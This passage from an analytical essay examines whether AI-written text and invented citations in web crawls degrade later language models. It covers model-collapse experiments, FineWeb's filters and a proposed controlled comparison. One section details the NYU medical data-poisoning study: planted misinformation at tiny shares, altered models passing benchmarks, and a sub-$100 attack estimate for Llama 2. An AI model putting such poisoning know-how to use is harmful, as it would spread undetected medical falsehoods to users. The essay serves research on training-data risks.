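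Editing with AI adds another kind of loop. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly processes its own output without retraining. Its analysis does not rule out sentences becoming more varied. Running human drafts through a chatbot may therefore have a different effect from training on a chatbot's output.

The experiments are also very small. The largest language model that Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob's teams used had 204 million parameters. TinyStories contains 470 million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, about 32,000 times as many. Wang and colleagues point out that full-scale experiments would be extremely expensive because they require repeatedly retraining large models.

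Language models also wrote much of the "real" text in these experiments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and another language model wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. Both teams tested whether a small model's imitation could replace a large model's text. That is a reasonable way to study collapse, but it doesn't directly show how AI text affects a model that would otherwise learn from human writing.

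### What average scores can't detect

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which examines whether synthetic data makes social biases worse, notes that earlier work has measured collapse mainly by how output distributions change and how well models predict text. Because these measures are averages, a single learned falsehood barely affects them. If a model memorised an invented reference and its loss on each of the real reference's 30 tokens rose by 10 as a result, its average loss on a test set of a million tokens would rise by 0.0003. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report losses to two decimal places.

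Average scores can also look good while factual accuracy declines. *SynthSentry* describes earlier experiments in which language models remained fluent while making more factual errors. This decline is closer to the harm that fabrications might do, though it still isn't evidence that a model has learned a particular falsehood.

Collapse could even remove some fabrications, because rare items disappear first and a fabricated paper like "Education governance and datafication" is rare in any large collection of text. But it would also remove real papers that few people cite, and models tend to invent references on subjects where their training data contains little text. A collapsing model might stop producing that fabricated title, then invent a new one when someone asked for a paper on school data.

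Researchers could test how fabrications spread through training by planting made-up references in the training text, varying how often each one appears, and asking every later generation of models about them by name. None of the training experiments described here did this.

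## Whether real training data and later models show damage

Outsiders can seldom trace an error from a web page to a commercial model, because developers rarely publish the text they train on. One exception is "vegetative electron microscopy", a term that sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. A model that keeps producing it almost certainly learned it in training.

### A nonsense term that several models learned

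A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the term "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater and reported it on PubPeer that November. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, then found it in several others, mostly by authors in Iran. According to Retraction Watch (2025), he also suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. In that article, the word "vegetative", from a phrase about cell walls, sits directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

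Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the term "vegetative electron microscopy" to a scanning error in two papers from the 1950s and a later translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Apparently because of this mix-up, papers from 2017 and 2019 used the nonsense term in English captions and abstracts. The term therefore appeared before ChatGPT existed. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

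The three researchers tested whether language models had learned the term by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which came out years after GPT-3, still made the error. Based on what is known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the models most likely learned the term from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages.

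The training data fit that conclusion. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) that GPT-2 trained only on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while GPT-3's data included pages from Common Crawl. But GPT-3 also had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 might have missed the term even if it had trained on the same pages.

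This is good evidence that a published error can get into models from two companies and persist through several generations. It doesn't show how often a chatbot would use the term in ordinary conversation, since the test passages led up to it. It also doesn't show that models put the term into the newer papers. Snoswell and colleagues found that the term became more common in the 2020s, when AI writing tools were spreading, but anyone translating from Farsi could make the same mistake.

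Publishers didn't all treat the term as an error. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper, for several reasons, and MDPI corrected another. Elsevier at first defended the term in a 2024 paper as short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although the paper was describing cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. A developer could remove the term from training data by deleting every page that contains it, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

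### Planting medical falsehoods

The microscopy case can't show how many copies of an error it takes to affect a model, because nobody knows how many were in the training data. Researchers can control the number by planting falsehoods themselves, as Alber and colleagues at New York University did in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025).

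Researchers started with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mentioned these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation, then made copies of The Pile in which this misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

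The team then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, reports an increase of about 5% in the likelihood of an inaccurate response. The two figures may measure different things, since even a model trained on unaltered text gets some medical questions wrong. The evidence for harm at this share, the lowest tested, is modest. Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the misinformation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 26 experiments.

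The altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have released a harmful model without noticing. Further training and more careful prompts didn't repair the damage. But software that compared the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works.

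Other researchers have changed models' behaviour by planting small amounts of text in their training data. These experiments show that a model can learn falsehoods from a tiny share of its data, at least when someone designed that share to teach those falsehoods.

### Why invented references are harder to learn

Invented references make up a much smaller share of training data, and they don't repeat one message. The New York team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. If those articles again make up 0.001% of the training data, they contain 20 million tokens, or 500 each.

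If a reference takes up 30 tokens, the 137 papers known to cite "Education governance and datafication" contain about 4,100 tokens of that reference, roughly one five-thousandth of the planted amount. All the invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for 2025 would total about 4.4 million tokens, less than a quarter of the planted amount. Those tokens are spread across many different nonexistent works, most of which probably appear only once or twice.

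A planted article also gives a model more to learn from than an invented reference does. An article can state a false claim, give reasons for it and repeat it in other words, and thousands of other articles can support it, while a reference is one line in a list. The New York team also replaced genuine text about the topics, so their models were trained on less material that contradicted the misinformation, whereas an invented reference leaves the real papers on its subject in place.

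Models could learn invented references more easily than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. They already tend to produce titles of this kind, so a few examples might be enough to make a model favour one version. Training data can also contain the same page many times. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, a public training collection of 15 trillion tokens, first removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots. This discarded up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots but hardly improved the resulting model. They got better results by removing duplicates only within each snapshot, so FineWeb can include a copy of the same page from every snapshot that contains it.

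A faulty article that stays online for years could therefore appear dozens of times. But even ten copies of each of the 137 papers would contain only about 41,000 tokens of the Williamson reference, and FineWeb is more than seven times as large as Llama 2's training set.

Misrepresented sources may be more like the planted medical articles. If hundreds of papers cite the same real trial for a result it didn't find, the training data contains the same false claim in many different wordings, each with a real reference. The audits don't count such errors, so nobody knows how often they occur.

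### What a quality filter lets through

Before a model can learn a fabrication, the page containing it has to pass the developer's filters. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their filtering methods as trade secrets. The filtering steps OpenAI has made public, such as excluding spam sites and removing duplicates, don't check facts.

FineWeb is useful here because Penedo and colleagues published the data and the rules they used to filter it. They removed pages from a list of adult sites, pages that their software scored below 0.65 for being in English, and pages with too much repetition. They also removed pages where few lines ended in punctuation, or where at least 67% of the lines were shorter than 30 characters. These rules work well against menus, adverts and lists of keywords, but a journal article with an invented reference should pass all of them.

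Even complete nonsense can pass the filters used to select training data. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made pages. It strings together words that often follow one another, without regard to meaning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports finding one of these pages in FineWeb, with a remark about the Red Sox and the Dutch that ends "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter scored the page 0.985 for English. When the researchers applied FineWeb's rules to archived maze pages, 3.0% passed. The snapshot containing the page held 34 maze pages, so they would expect about one to pass.

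The filter therefore removed most of the nonsense, but it did so by judging the text's form. A more selective filter may even favour the documents in which invented references appear. To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection, Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a program that needed less computing power to imitate its ratings. They kept only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5, which removed 92% of FineWeb. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scholarly papers better than models trained on FineWeb, which suggests that the filter kept relatively more academic writing. A respectable paper with two false references would probably score well.

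For AI text in general, filters that favour well-known sites should work better. Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the increase in AI-written and AI-edited pages came from poorly connected sites. A developer who gave those sites less weight would avoid much of the new AI text and some of the risk of a general decline. But developers have good reason to include arXiv and PubMed Central, so this would do much less about invented references there.

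### Models trained on different years of the web

If AI text were making training data worse, a model trained on web pages from 2024 might perform worse than the same model trained on pages from 2021. Researchers have compared models trained on pages from different years, though mainly for other reasons.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an account of how the company built the collection, describes a 2024 comparison of the 96 snapshots. For each snapshot, the researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens of text. They tested all 192 models on the same benchmarks and averaged the results for each snapshot. The work took more than 60,000 hours on H100 processors.

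Some snapshots produced much better models than others, and the most recent ones did well. Hugging Face wondered whether AI text was helping, so it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that the new text didn't seem to do drastic harm and might even have improved the models, but that much larger training runs could turn out differently.

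That is a fair reading, but the comparison couldn't have detected a small effect. Snapshots from before ChatGPT also differed widely, and the team found no conclusive explanation, so a half-point loss from AI text would have been hard to distinguish from those differences. The newest snapshot dated from early 2024, when AI text made up a smaller share of the web than it does now. Model collapse theory also predicts that damage would be hardest to see in small training runs, where a shortage of data causes most of the error.

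A newer comparison covers more of the period since ChatGPT. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year of three web collections. FineWeb-Edu covers 2013 to 2025, Nemotron-CC runs to 2024, and DCLM-Baseline ends in 2022. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The researchers then tested how well each one predicted text from every other year, using

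excess loss = L(*s*, *t*) − L(*t*, *t*)

L(*s*, *t*) is the loss that a model trained on text from year *s* has on text from year *t*, and lower is better. Some years' text is harder to predict, and subtracting L(*t*, *t*), the loss of a model trained on year *t* itself, adjusts for this.

Models did best on text from years close to the one they were trained on, and excess loss grew steadily as the gap widened. They did worse when trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the reverse. An AI detector's scores for the text were flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply, but the collections had been changing for years before that, partly for reasons unrelated to how people write. In 2017, for example, Common Crawl expanded the range of sites it covered.

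These results describe a mismatch between years. If AI text had damaged the models trained on text from 2024 and 2025, they should be unusually bad at predicting older, human-written text. But the gap in time would make them somewhat worse at it anyway, and the formula can't separate the two causes. The formula can also hide damage, because the baseline for each year is the model trained on that year's text. If training on 2025 text produced a poor model, that model would predict 2025 text badly too, which would make models trained on earlier years look better by comparison.

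The same team ran a more direct test of whether recent text is worth using. It trained some models on all the FineWeb text available up to a given date and others on only the last five years of it. The models trained on the last five years usually did better at predicting the following year's web pages and PubMed text, though not arXiv papers, so recent text was evidently still useful. But the following year's pages also contain AI writing, and a model could score better partly by learning to imitate it. Better text prediction also doesn't show that a model gets more facts right.

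*Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) found that English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl grew more similar to one another between 2013 and 2025, and used the trend to estimate when model collapse might become a serious threat. The study trained no models on the text. The rise in similarity began well before the public had chatbots, so it is a weak basis for predicting what chatbots will do. Satharasi and Iyengar suggest that earlier translation software was responsible, although a change in the mix of articles from year to year could also contribute.

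Low-quality text may matter less than expected. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered Common Crawl text. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered text gave a lower loss than every filtered version. Each filter had improved the results in Penedo and colleagues' tests, but their models were small. Larger models may be better at learning from good pages despite the bad ones.

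That is reassuring about spam and broken formatting, which look different from good writing. A model can learn to tell a page of repeated keywords from a journal article, but no such difference marks a false reference in an otherwise sound article.

### Why better models don't settle the question

Public models have kept improving while the web has filled with AI text, and the best ones now rarely invent references when asked for a literature review. AI text evidently hasn't caused severe damage that developers can't avoid. It could still have done smaller harm, hidden by the many other changes developers made over the same years. If better methods would have raised a test score by ten points and AI text in the training data lowered it by two, the public would see a gain of eight.

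Filtering alone can produce gains of that size. Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same amount of text and found that switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. A company that adopted such a filter in the year its web data got slightly worse would see only the improvement.

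Companies also train on machine-written text deliberately. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA note that the most selective filters discard 90% of the data, which leaves too little for the longest training runs. They relied less on such filters and had models rephrase web pages to produce more usable text. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the best part of their data, scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. They changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to rephrasing alone. But the result shows that a developer can use AI text without obvious harm if it controls what goes in. Unlike with text a crawler happens to find, the developer chooses the source pages and can check the output. If a source page contains an invented reference, though, the rephrased version may repeat it.

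Developers can also buy text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp. Companies have other reasons to sign such deals, especially copyright. But if the open web becomes a worse source, some of the damage may appear as higher spending on licences and filtering, while models' scores keep rising.

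Training a model to search first or decline to answer can also hide damage from its pretraining data. The model might then give fewer false references than its predecessor even if that data contained more of them. The falsehoods could still reappear when a user turns search off or asks about a subject they concern.

### The missing comparison

To measure the damage, researchers would train the same model twice, with and without the suspect text, and keep everything else the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes this design for a different question, whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. The researchers used a blocklist to flag documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of their pretraining data. They replaced the flagged documents with others drawn from the remaining text, so both versions came to 550 billion tokens. Without the replacements, the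 filtered model would have trained on less text, which might have caused any difference between the two.

Adapting this design to AI-drafted text would take at least three training sets, because the two possible harms need different comparisons.

| Training set | What the researchers change | What comparing it with the first set measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | |
| Without AI text | Replace AI-drafted pages with human-written pages on the same subjects | General decline |
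| Without invented references | Delete the invented references and leave the rest of each page | Learned falsehoods |

The second set is the hardest to build. AI text is more common on commercial sites than on university ones, so replacing it with random human pages would also change the subject matter. Detectors would miss some AI pages, which would make any harm look smaller than it is. Human-written pages about recent events have also become scarcer. For the third set, researchers could start with the references that smaller audits have confirmed by hand. FineWeb lists the address and crawl date of every page, so they could count how many copies of each reference it contains.

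They could then measure how likely each model is to produce those exact references. A model might come up with some of them without having seen them, so the researchers would also need a control group of invented references that nobody had published:

learned effect = (published, original − published, cleaned) − (unpublished, original − unpublished, cleaned)

Each term is the average log-probability that a model gives to a set of references, and "cleaned" means the model trained without the invented references. If the original model gave higher probabilities than the cleaned model to the invented references that were published, but not to the unpublished ones, it must have learned the published ones from the training text.

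None of the studies described here makes this comparison or otherwise tests whether a later model learned an invented reference that had been published. The microscopy case comes closest, but it concerns a three-word term that people and scanning software created. Outsiders could run a weaker test on commercial models by turning off web search and asking about a fabrication, using some models from before it was published and some from after. They would need many fabrications and a similar control group, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

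The full comparison wouldn't need an especially large amount of computing for small models. Hugging Face trained 192 models on 27 billion tokens each, which took about 310 chip-hours per model. At that rate, training a model of the same size on 550 billion tokens would take about 6,400 chip-hours. Training two models on each of the three sets would take about 38,000, less than Hugging Face used to compare snapshots. The result might not apply to the largest commercial models, which memorise more. Only their developers could run the test at that scale, and they often keep their filtering methods secret.
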